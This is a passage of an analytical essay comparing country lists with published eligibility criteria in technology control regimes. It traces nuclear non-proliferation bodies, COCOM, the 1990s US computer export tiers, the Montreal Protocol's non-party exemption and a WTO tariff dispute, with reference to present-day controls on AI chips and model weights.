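# Country lists and eligibility criteria in technology control regimes, from nuclear exports to AI

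## Two ways to decide who may have a controlled technology

Technology control regimes are the laws and agreements by which governments restrict trade in goods and knowledge that could help someone build weapons or mount attacks. Most of the controlled items also have civilian uses. They include reactor fuel, valves, lasers, fast computers and, since October 2022, the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI). Each regime must decide which items to cover and who may have them. Engineers can settle much of the first question by measurement, but the second is political. Governments have answered it in two ways, by listing countries or by setting eligibility criteria.

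One way to decide who may have a controlled technology is a country list, which names the states that are allowed, restricted or barred. The United States keeps several, including Country Group D:5, its list of arms-embargoed states, which includes China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) shows how much of American chip policy now depends on whether a company has its headquarters in a D:5 state. The other way is to write eligibility criteria, which are general conditions that name nobody and that any state, company or site may try to meet, such as "The buyer must open all its nuclear material to international inspection."

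In practice, rules often combine the two. Officials write a general test and then list the states they judge to pass or fail it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. It requires a licence for most exports of advanced AI chips to places with "an unacceptable risk of diversion", where diversion means the passing of a controlled item from its approved recipient to a forbidden one. The same sentence names the places as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. An exporter with a customer in Bangkok needs only to check the list, but a Thai official who wants the country removed from it has to consider the test and who applies it.

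### The treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers

Nuclear trade has the longest record with both designs, and three institutions govern it. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states acquire them. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, and they accept inspection of their peaceful nuclear work. All parties keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination" and undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the treaty.

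The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out safeguards, which are checks meant to verify that nuclear material stays out of weapons. How much its inspectors may see depends on the agreement a state has signed. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, 182 states had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material by May 2023. The agency calls this comprehensive safeguards, while the nuclear trade calls it full-scope safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT volunteer certain facilities, and the agency chooses which of those to inspect. India, Pakistan and Israel have agreements that cover only specified material and sites. Nuclear Engineering International reported that four states that had joined the NPT had still not brought a full-scope agreement into force at the end of 2023, and that the IAEA could draw no conclusions about them.

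The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets export guidelines for sellers. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with American heavy water. Seven supplier governments began meeting in London the next year to prevent a repeat (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). The group now has 48 member governments, including the United States, Russia and China. It is not a treaty body, it has no secretariat, and its guidelines are not legally binding. Each member writes them into its own legislation and decides its own export licences. One set of guidelines covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors and fuel, and the other covers dual-use goods. Since 1992 the central condition has been that a non-nuclear-weapon state must have full-scope safeguards before a member sells it items made for nuclear use. The group waived this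 condition for India in 2008. The NSG decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

### AI chips and model weights

An AI chip is a processor built to do very many calculations at once. Developers link thousands of them in data centres, first to train a model and then to run it for users. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that encode the trained model, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model. Two researchers who studied the security of weights for the research organisation RAND described them to SecurityWeek as "a very, very long series of numbers", often billions or trillions of them. Chips and weights are quite different for an export control officer, because chips are physical objects that come from a few factories and have to be shipped across borders, while weights are a file that a thief can copy without the owner noticing.

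States control AI chips and model weights because of what capable models might do in the wrong hands. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, lists the American government's worries: military and intelligence uses, help for non-experts in making weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and mass surveillance. BIS also expects large economic and social benefits where "validated entities" run such models under secure conditions. The choice of recipient matters so much because the technology is useful as well as dangerous; if it were only dangerous, a ban would be enough. The rule put model weights under US export control for the first time, but BIS never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026. As Morrison Foerster point out, this also removed the export classification for weights.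 Controls on chips remain.

### A general rule that picks out five states

A country's obligations under the NPT depend on whether it is a nuclear-weapon state, which Article IX defines as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967.

On its face, that sentence sets a criterion that can be checked against any state's history, and it names no country. But governments signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off date, when it was already known which states qualified. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China had tested in time. No other state had, and none could still qualify, so a list of five names would have had the same effect.

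India has manufactured and exploded a nuclear device, but it missed the definition's cutoff date by seven years, so under the treaty it is a non-nuclear-weapon state regardless of its arsenal. The NSG's description of itself, published by the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), still attributes India's 1974 explosion to "a non-nuclear-weapon State" and the May 1998 tests by India and Pakistan to two such states.

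India could join the NPT at any time, because the treaty is open to all states, but only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It would have to give up its weapons and accept inspection of everything nuclear that remained. The treaty therefore contains both an attainable condition, meaning one that an excluded state can meet by its own future conduct, and a condition that no excluded state can ever meet. Amending the cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status is hardly a realistic option. Article VIII requires the approval of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto the addition of a sixth.

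A nuclear-weapon state that dismantled its last warhead would also keep its status, because it would still have tested before 1967.

The date rule did serve the treaty's purpose, which was to stop the number of nuclear powers from growing. Had the drafters left the date out and let any state qualify by testing a weapon, they would have created a legal reward for what they wanted to prevent. There is a real argument for a closed class when the hazard is possession of the technology itself. But the drafters' general wording did not make the class look open, and the states outside it have long resented it.

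### Five questions to put to a rule

General wording, then, settles rather little. Five questions get further, and they can be put to a chip rule as well as to a treaty:

1. Is the condition stated generally?
2. Can an outsider meet it by its own conduct?
3. Who judges, and on what evidence?
4. Does meeting it bring admission, or only a vote?
5. What removes a member?

The date rule is general but not attainable. The NSG's requirement of full-scope safeguards is both, at least in form. A government that wants to buy a reactor knows what it has to sign, and most governments have signed it. Accepting the safeguards is much harder for a state that already has nuclear weapons, because inspectors with access to all its nuclear material would find the weapons programme. Such a state may refuse the condition even though it is attainable on paper.

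The date rule is unusually easy to apply because nuclear tests are hard to hide and even harder to dispute fifty years later. It is also easy to establish whether a state has a full-scope safeguards agreement, but harder to judge whether the state is keeping it. In September 2026 the IAEA voted to refer Iran's alleged breach of its non-proliferation obligations to the UN Security Council. Iran's representative called the resolution a political tool rather than a technical document, as 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*. The NPT review conference had already ended in deadlock over Iran in May, according to Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. Because inspectors gather the evidence but states vote on it, a state that loses the vote can dismiss the result as political.

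For dual-use goods, the NSG leaves the decision to each exporting government, which asks whether the item suits its declared use, whether the buyer has a history of clandestine purchasing, and whether the buyer's country has export controls good enough to prevent diversion. Two honest officials could apply these criteria to the same order and disagree. Members try to limit such disagreements by notifying one another of refusals, and a government considering an order that another has refused is supposed to consult before approving it. Otherwise a buyer could go from exporter to exporter until one approved the sale.

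Eligibility means meeting the conditions, while admission is the decision to let the applicant in, which may remain political however precise the conditions are. In the NPT, the two coincide for non-nuclear-weapon states. When a government deposits its instrument of accession, the treaty enters into force for it on the same day, without a vote.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), by contrast, publishes five factors for members to consider, "among others", when a government applies to join. The applicant should be able to supply the controlled items, act in accordance with the guidelines, and have an export control law in force. It should belong to and fully comply with the NPT, one of five regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaties, or "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement". It should also support international efforts against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.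 NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes a procedure, dating from 1993, under which all members must agree to invite a new state, so a government can satisfy every published factor and still not be admitted. A government may also declare unilaterally that it will follow the guidelines. Members will count this in its favour if it applies, but the declaration itself carries no rights or privileges.

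Similarly, a buyer needs full-scope safeguards but can still be refused. Under the Non-Proliferation Principle, which the NSG adopted in 1994, a member should authorise a transfer only when satisfied that it will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, regardless of the other guidelines.

Drafters give the least attention to removal. The NPT has no article for expelling a party, though a state can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. In November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the authorities to review withdrawing from the treaty, 刁 and 沙达提 reported. The NSG's account of itself describes how a government joins but not how one could be expelled. In 2005 the group did agree on a procedure towards suspending nuclear transfers to buyer countries that break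 their safeguards agreements, though each member decides for itself. The lack of removal rules matters because a criterion that applies only on the day of entry is much weaker than one a state has to keep meeting.

### What each design has going for it

Critics tend to underrate how practical lists are. A shipping clerk or customs officer can check a name in seconds. Under the US export control statute, rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely", a phrase the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. On predictability at least, a list is hard to beat, provided the government does not keep changing it.

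A list can also rest on reasons that no government will publish. Suppose an intelligence service learns that a foreign ministry is using front companies to buy centrifuge parts. Officials can add the country to a list overnight without giving reasons, whereas a published criterion narrow enough to catch the ministry would reveal how it had been caught. A list can also reflect trust between allies. Decades of joint planning and shared secrets are a sensible reason to treat one buyer differently from another, but they are hard to reduce to a checklist. Even a body with published criteria relies on such trust. The NSG keeps its meetings confidential so that members can speak frankly. All of them met the entry conditions, but Reitmann finds that they now share less information with each other because several regard one another as geopolitical competitors.

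Iraq is the standard case against relying on formal conditions alone. Although it was an NPT party, it used imported dual-use goods in a clandestine weapons programme. The NSG responded by adding criteria in its 1992 dual-use guidelines and then adopting the Non-Proliferation Principle in 1994, which gave exporters discretion to override the criteria.

Published criteria give states a reason to comply, because a state that fails a condition knows what would change its position, whereas a blacklisted state has no particular step to take. It is difficult to say how strong this incentive has been in the nuclear case. The 182 full-scope safeguards agreements are weak evidence that the NSG's supply condition worked, because the NPT obliges its non-nuclear-weapon parties to sign such agreements anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel, the three states the condition was best placed to influence, have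 not accepted it.

Criteria also help suppliers answer outsiders who accuse them of favouritism. The Nuclear Suppliers Group denies on its website that its guidelines are discriminatory. It says that members must give the same assurances as anyone else when they import, that most members are major importers, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Reitmann reports that export controls of every kind covered 2% of the European Union's exports in 2022 and led to refusals for 0.04%. The refusal figure is somewhat reassuring, but it excludes orders that buyers never placed because they expected a refusal.

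This is a fairly good defence of how the group treats buyers, but a weaker answer to the complaint that outsiders must live under conditions they had no part in writing. The NSG says it understands the reasons for that complaint, but it responds by citing its purposes of preventing proliferation and making peaceful trade easier. Its 48 member governments still write the conditions and decide who may join the group.

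## Embargo lists and computer tiers, 1949 to 2001

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, to keep militarily useful goods out of the Soviet bloc. Like the later Nuclear Suppliers Group, it was informal, with no treaty behind it, and its members decided important cases by consensus. But COCOM's members had particular adversaries, and they named them rather than describing their targets in general terms.

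### How COCOM worked

By 1987 COCOM's members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, a study of American and foreign export controls. COCOM was based in Paris and kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and dual-use goods. An item went on a list only if all members agreed. The criteria for the dual-use list covered goods designed mainly for military use, goods embodying know-how that would significantly help a weapons maker, and goods that the target states lacked and could not soon make for themselves. These criteria determined which goods to control. To decide who could have them, COCOM used a set of "proscribed destinations" that included the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China.

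A member that wanted to sell a listed item to one of these destinations could seek an exception. Every member had to approve sales of the most advanced goods. Members looked favourably on a middle group of goods if the sale met conditions in notes to the list. For some less sensitive items the exporting government only had to give 30 days' notice, and for the least sensitive it decided alone and sent in monthly statistics. The veto over other members' sales made COCOM much stricter than the NSG, where each government issues its own licences.

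The members treated their targets differently. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, they stopped granting exceptions to the general embargo for the Soviet Union but continued to consider them for Eastern Europe. At the end of 1985 they eased the rules for China, leaving certain equipment in 27 categories to each government's discretion. Both changes had more to do with diplomacy than with the goods, since a member could now send China a machine without the others' approval even if the same machine might still be barred to the Soviet Union.

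Much of the resentment came from member countries. Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan argued for years that the lists were too long, and that removing widely available goods would help members enforce the rest. They also objected to American re-export rules, under which Washington claimed authority over American goods that had left the country, foreign products containing American parts or technology, and sales by American companies' foreign subsidiaries. The allies had accepted such claims in 1949, when they depended on American aid and could buy many advanced products nowhere else. By the 1980s Canada, France and Britain had passed laws to protect themselves from American jurisdiction. In June 1982 President Reagan extended a ban on equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American firms, but he withdrew it that November.

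### Section 5(k): treatment as a member without membership

Several industrial economies outside COCOM could buy Western technology and resell it, which left a gap in its controls. The National Academies name Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore as states without comparable control systems, so American re-export rules had most of their effect there.

In 1985 Congress amended section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act so that, if a non-member agreed to impose export restrictions comparable to COCOM's, American exporters could ship to it on the same terms as to members. Most applications for individual licences would be approved automatically unless the Commerce Department refused them within 15 working days, or 30 if it asked for more time. A general licence called G-COM would also let companies ship less sensitive controlled goods without applying. The agreement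 did not give the non-member a seat on COCOM in Paris or a say over its lists.

How much a government had to change depended on the controls it already had. Austria enforced the conditions that foreign suppliers placed on their goods, but it restricted Austrian-made goods only to prevent shortages or price swings. Controls comparable to COCOM's would presumably have had to cover Austrian-made goods too, which was awkward for a neutral country. South Korea already refused direct trade with the proscribed destinations because it feared that goods would end up in North Korea, so it had less to give up.

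South Korea and Hong Kong both appear to have benefited. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), gave a re-export privilege to COCOM's former "participating and cooperating countries". It excluded Hong Kong and South Korea by name from this privilege for the fastest computers, which implies that they belonged to the cooperating group. Australia, New Zealand, Austria, Switzerland and Sweden also had arrangements with the United States by 1987, though the degree of cooperation varied.

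Section 5(k) does much better on the five questions than the embargo it served. Its condition was general, and an outsider could meet it by writing and enforcing a law, while a proscribed state had no similar route off COCOM's list. Its weak point was that the United States decided what the vague word "comparable" meant by choosing whether to sign an agreement. As for removal, the section tied the benefits to an agreement, so dealing with a partner whose enforcement later slipped was largely a matter for diplomacy.

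A related provision shows that published criteria can have little effect when officials do not want to apply them. The same act directed the president to certify COCOM members and cooperating countries whose export controls met certain standards. Once a country was certified, the government could no longer restrict exports to it, with limited exceptions. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reported that the executive branch had not certified any country. It is unlikely that all of them fell short, since they included America's closest allies. More likely, officials did not want to give up the power to refuse exports.

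COCOM closed in 1994, partly because its members could no longer agree on which destinations to control (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report to Congress). An embargo list depends on a shared enemy, and the Soviet Union had dissolved. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, does not name target countries. It began with 33 states and has membership criteria, including effective export controls, but no member can veto another's sale, even one that other members have refused to make.

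### Four tiers for fast computers

After COCOM ended, the United States had to decide for itself who could buy its fastest computers. These machines could be used to design aircraft and forecast the weather, but also to simulate nuclear explosions. In October 1995 President Clinton's press secretary, Mike McCurry, hinted at the coming policy when he said that "London is not like dealing with Baghdad" (Los Angeles Times, *Clinton to Ease Export Rules on Computers*). The rule that followed in January 1996 put every country into one of four tiers.

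Officials measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which they calculated by formula from a machine's design. A good personal computer in 1998 rated about 400 MTOPS. *Export Controls* (1998), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), gives the number of countries in each tier.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence, January 1996 |
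|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, South-East Asia, South Africa, Hungary and Poland | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and most of the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related users; above 7,000 for everyone |
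| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For almost any computer, with refusal the normal answer |

Only Tier 3 had a separate rule for military users, which also covered anyone working on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, an exporter could therefore sell to an Indian bank without a licence but needed one to sell to an Indian missile laboratory. Officials judged licence applications for military users case by case, considering the buyer's activities and its government's involvement in proliferation and ties to countries of concern. They generally approved applications to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users.

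Officials could also attach site conditions to a licence, choosing from 36 listed in the 1996 rule. The buyer might have to post guards, keep the machine in one secure building, inspect the usage logs every day and pay for a quarterly audit by an independent consultant. It might also have to bar nationals of Tier 4 countries and accept American inspections at short notice. The importing government had to certify the buyer's promises. These conditions were demanding, but a computer centre in a distrusted country could meet them. They also addressed the actual danger much more directly than restrictions based on the buyer's country did.

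### Six criteria behind the lists

The tiers were lists of countries that officials drew up using six criteria, according to GAO: evidence of weapons programmes or other activities of security concern; adherence to non-proliferation and export control regimes; the effectiveness of the export control system, including the risk of diversion; overall relations with the United States; any UN sanctions; and licensing history.

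A government could act on most of these criteria, for example by joining a regime or prosecuting smugglers. Its relations with the United States also depended on Washington. It could not change its geography, which counted too. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that Tier 3 countries posed a risk either through their own behaviour or "by virtue of the regions they inhabited".

India, Pakistan and Israel were in Tier 3, presumably because they had nuclear programmes and had not joined the NPT. Israel's close relations with the United States evidently did not make up for this. NPT status was not the only criterion, since Estonia, Jordan and Kuwait had all joined the treaty and were also in Tier 3. Andorra was in Tier 3 too, although its only neighbours, France and Spain, were in Tier 1. The rule listed Laos in both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

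An Indian official seeking a better tier would have had little information on which to base an argument. The section of the rule that set up the tiers listed countries and computer speeds but did not give the six criteria, their weights or a pass mark. GAO published the criteria more than two and a half years later. The National Security Council refused its auditors' request for the analysis behind the final decision. The bureau had issued the rule without prior public notice, using an exemption for military and foreign affairs, and it kept foreign governments' comments out of the public file.

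In August 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) promoted Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland to Tier 1. The three Central European states had joined NATO that March, and Brazil had joined the NPT the year before, so the promotions fit the criteria. But the United States decided whom to promote, and a country that met the criteria was not entitled to promotion. From 1997 the president also had to give Congress 120 days' notice before taking a country out of Tier 3, and the law excluded some countries from this procedure. The United States could demote a country that had not breached any published condition.

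### Cost, evasion and the limits of inspection

The 1996 reform made computer export licences rare. GAO found that the Commerce Department approved 395 in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. American companies exported 3,967 fast computers between January 1996 and September 1997, of which 72% went to Tier 1 and only 220, or about 6%, went to Tier 3. China received 77 and India 19, all without individual licences.

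Congress tightened the system in November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Even so, GAO's 1999 audit, *Computer Export Controls*, counted 4,092 machines approved for the sensitive countries by August of that year, including 1,924 for China. Only 141 of the total, or 3.4%, had required a licence. Tier 3 status therefore briefly delayed most civilian buyers rather than blocking them, though the figures leave out customers who never tried to buy.

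The controls also seem to have cost American sellers little. Manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no Tier 3 sales to foreign competitors, according to GAO's September 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*. Japan, the main rival, had similar controls, and American officials believed that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. The industry argued more broadly that export revenue pays for the research that keeps the United States ahead. McLoughlin and Fergusson thought this argument might have merit but noted that China took only 3% of American computer exports in 2004.

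Evasion was harder to measure. In the best-known case, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained American computers without a licence. GAO counted 17 machines, while McLoughlin and Fergusson counted 16. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial centre in the same town. In another case, a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer that ended up at a Chinese military research institute. China returned it in 1997. Hong Kong was in Tier 2 and therefore more trusted than China, and any system that sorts by country is vulnerable to sales that pass through a more trusted place.

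The rule for military users depended on knowing who they were. At first exporters had to identify these users themselves, and government and industry officials told GAO that companies lacked the information to do so, particularly in China. Some companies reported their resellers as the final users. Inspectors could visit a computer after delivery, but they could confirm only that it was still there, because it was easy to hide what it was running and they had no computer training. China reportedly agreed to visits only in June 1998. Britain, France and Germany did not admit American inspectors either, but made the checks themselves and passed on the results.

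### Why the measure failed

The MTOPS threshold, seemingly the most objective part of the system, had to be revised repeatedly. In 1992 the Commerce Department had defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS, less than half the speed of a 1998 personal computer. The limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 started at 7,000 in January 1996. Clinton announced a rise to 12,300 in July 1999, to 20,000 in February 2000 and to 28,000 that August, when he also abolished the separate, lower limit for military users. In January 2001, in the sixth revision of the computer rules since 1993, he raised the Tier 3 limit to 85,000, about twelve times the 1996 level.

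The White House's 1995 announcement, *Export Controls on Computers*, justified the original limits on the grounds that computers up to 7,000 MTOPS would soon be on sale everywhere and that many important military applications began at about 10,000 MTOPS. By August 2000, any Tier 3 buyer could have a computer of up to 28,000 MTOPS without an individual licence, nearly three times the level at which those applications began. The government based the new limit on what the market would soon offer, setting it slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor machine it expected to be widely available in early 2001.

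GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective, mainly because many ordinary computers could be linked into a cluster to work on one problem. Engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, from parts that anyone could buy. The report pictured a cluster at a research centre in India, though not necessarily one that fast. But scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because its operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have automated. The controls may therefore still have caused some inconvenience.

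MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine. It depended almost entirely on the processor's clock rate and ignored how fast data moved between the processor, the memory and other computers. As early as 1997, a group of officials, industry representatives and academics found that a computer's actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

In the first of its two main audits, in 1998, GAO criticised the government for relying on weak evidence to relax controls. A Stanford University study had concluded, without proof, that the computers were uncontrollable, and GAO found that Tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers. By the second audit, two years later, technology had changed, and GAO said that the remaining controls did not work. In both audits, GAO complained that nobody had worked out which countries could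 do what with which computers. The August 2000 justification to Congress discussed 22 military applications, although an earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172 within the new limit.

In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a test ban. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests that May, because they now had test data. A new nuclear state would need only personal computers for the simple weapons it could build. The danger therefore depended as much on the buyer's test data and expertise as on the machine's speed, but the tiers and thresholds did not take the buyer's data or expertise into account.

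In January 2001, the Clinton White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) conceded that there were no effective ways left to control computer hardware. It said that the administration would rather remove most of the controls, including those on Tier 3, but keep those on specialised software, such as codes for designing weapons. However, the 1997 law still required MTOPS limits for the lower tiers, and the next president was about to take office. Clinton settled for merging Tier 2 into Tier 1, which left three groups of countries, the same number as in the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that the United States was still sorting computer buyers into tiers in June 2006, although it had by then replaced MTOPS with a new measure.

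## What trade and environmental law require of fair conditions, 1987 to 2004

While American officials were sorting computer buyers into tiers by criteria they did not publish, governments in other fields had to justify unequal treatment of states in public. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, banned trade in them with states outside the treaty but allowed an exemption for those that kept to its limits. World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings in 1998, 2001 and 2004 dealt with governments that gave some trading partners better terms than others. This law hardly applies to export controls, but the people who made it had to give reasons, which officials who draw up export control lists seldom do.

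### An exemption for outsiders that comply

Article 4 of the protocol forbids parties to import controlled substances, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans, from states that have not joined. Without this ban, a manufacturer could have moved its plant to one of those states and sold the chemicals back to parties. Since 1993 the article has also forbidden exports to states that have not joined. Under the current text, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Article 4*, parties also agree to discourage exports of technology for making or using the substances, unless it helps to contain, recycle, destroy or replace them.

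The parties considered a further ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. They concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that this was not feasible, presumably because a customs officer could not tell which boards had been cleaned that way.

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets parties trade with a non-party that complies fully with the treaty's limits on the chemicals, complies with Article 4 itself by refusing to trade with other non-parties, and has submitted figures to show this. The original 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* exempted only imports from such a state, and the parties later added exports to it. The restrictions on technology still apply to trade with such a state.

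The meeting of all the parties decides whether to grant the exemption. A state that wants it sends the treaty's secretariat the figures that parties report every year on their production, imports and exports of each substance, and an Implementation Committee of ten governments reviews them. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that the committee had considered data from 22 states and accepted the data from 13 as sufficient, so the exemption was not automatic. However, the committee followed up on missing figures without checking the accuracy of those it had, and its members represented their governments rather than serving as independent experts.

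The parties used the clause, and the earliest cases in the secretariat's list, UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol*, date from November 1992. UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia, which had not yet joined, starting on the day the export ban began. Without naming countries, a companion decision, UNEP's *Decision IV/17C* (1992), exempted any complying non-party from the export ban until the next meeting, provided it notified the secretariat and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993. At that meeting, UNEP's *Decision V/3* extended the exemption for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, on condition that they sent another year's figures.

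Later cases arose because the parties kept amending the treaty, and a state counts as a non-party for a given chemical until it accepts the limits on that chemical. In 2005, Belgium, Poland and Portugal had not finished ratifying a 1999 amendment that controlled the production of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a substitute for CFCs. UNEP's *Decision XVII/3* exempted them until the next annual meeting based on their data, and UNEP's *Decision XVII/4* gave Tajikistan the same terms. UNEP's *Decision XXIV/2* exempted seven more states, including Kenya, Bolivia and Chad, starting in January 2013, and set out a yearly procedure for applying.

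The clause does well on the five questions. Its condition is general, an outsider can meet it, the evidence is a set of figures, and the exemption lapses unless the parties renew it. But the parties applied it more narrowly than its wording suggests. In 1993 they had the secretariat remind the non-parties that had sent in figures that the trade restrictions applied to all non-parties, and then exempted only the four that were completing ratification. In 2012 they offered interim cover to other developing countries only if those countries declared that they intended to ratify. In practice the clause mostly gave latecomers more time to ratify, so it is a weaker precedent than it looks for a state that wants to be treated as a member but does not intend to join.

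Victor thinks the threat of losing trade helps explain why so many states joined. By November 2014 every state had ratified the protocol, and all but Mauritania had ratified the 1999 amendment. But developing countries that joined also received money and ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals, so the trade ban alone cannot explain why so many joined. Such incentives had a small test earlier, when the committee recommended withdrawing Mauritania's developing-country status because it had not reported its baseline data. Mauritania sent the data within days. But reporting data takes little effort, and Victor saw direct influence by the committee only where states found compliance fairly easy.

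### The European Union's twelve countries

Under the most-favoured-nation rule in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a WTO member that gives one country a trade advantage must give it to every other member. As an exception, a 1979 decision called the Enabling Clause lets richer members charge developing countries lower tariffs, provided the preferences are "non-discriminatory". The central issue in the dispute known as EC–Tariff Preferences was what "non-discriminatory" means.

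From 2002 the European Union ran a scheme with a general level of tariff cuts and several sets of extra cuts. One set, the Drug Arrangements, was for countries struggling with drug production and trafficking, and it let many of their goods in duty-free. The regulation named twelve countries, eleven of them in Latin America. The twelfth was Pakistan. India received only the general cuts, so its exporters paid duty on some goods that Pakistani competitors could sell duty-free. It complained in March 2002. (Over the NSG the two countries later took the opposite positions, with Pakistan asking for general criteria and India for a decision on its own record.)

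A WTO panel ruled for India in December 2003. It read "non-discriminatory" to mean identical tariff cuts for all developing countries, with narrow exceptions. Under that reading, hardly any criterion, however fair, could have justified larger cuts for some of them, and the EU appealed.

In *European Communities* (2004), the WTO Appellate Body rejected the panel's reading but still ruled against the EU. It started from another paragraph of the Enabling Clause, under which rich members should respond positively to the "development, financial and trade needs" of developing countries. It reasoned that because these needs vary, the response may vary too, as long as the same treatment is available to every beneficiary that shares the need.

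A need must exist by an objective standard, such as broad recognition in the WTO agreement or in the instruments of other international organisations, and not merely because a government asserts it. Tariff cuts must be capable of relieving the need, and they must not put unjustifiable burdens on other members.

The Drug Arrangements failed because they were a "closed list". The EU had no procedure for adding a thirteenth country, so a newly affected state would have had to wait for it to amend its law. It also had no criteria for choosing the twelve. When India asked about them during the panel proceedings, the EU replied that they were "not contained in a public document". Without criteria, the judges said, nobody could determine whether the choice was discriminatory. They also noted that a country whose drug problem had disappeared would have kept its preferences, because the EU's monitoring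 could not affect the list.

The EU argued that every developing country was a potential beneficiary. But in 2001 it had asked the WTO for a waiver because the arrangements were open only to the twelve countries. The EU had also written a better rule in the same regulation, which offered extra tariff cuts for meeting labour and environmental standards, with published criteria and a procedure for applying.

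The EU lost because it had to prove that its list was fair and had no criteria with which to prove it. The judges did not decide whether India's drug problem was as bad as Pakistan's or whether the twelve countries on the list were the wrong ones, and the EU may well have chosen sensibly.

An arbitrator gave the EU until 1 July 2005 to comply, according to the US Trade Representative's record of the case, *Conditions for the Granting of Tariff Preferences to Developing Countries*. The EU repealed the Drug Arrangements as of that date. Their replacement, GSP+, is set out in Articles 8 to 11 of a new regulation, according to *The WTO legality of the EU’s GSP+ arrangement* (2008). It offered the extra tariff cuts to economically vulnerable developing countries that ratified and carried out a set of international conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance, including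 drug control.

The EU's new scheme went further than the ruling required. Suffering from drug trafficking can serve as a general criterion, but no government would set out to meet it, whereas a government can decide to ratify a convention. The EU still judged whether a country had carried out the conventions well enough. India doubted that the scheme complied with the ruling and reserved the right to return to the WTO.

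### Comparable results instead of identical laws

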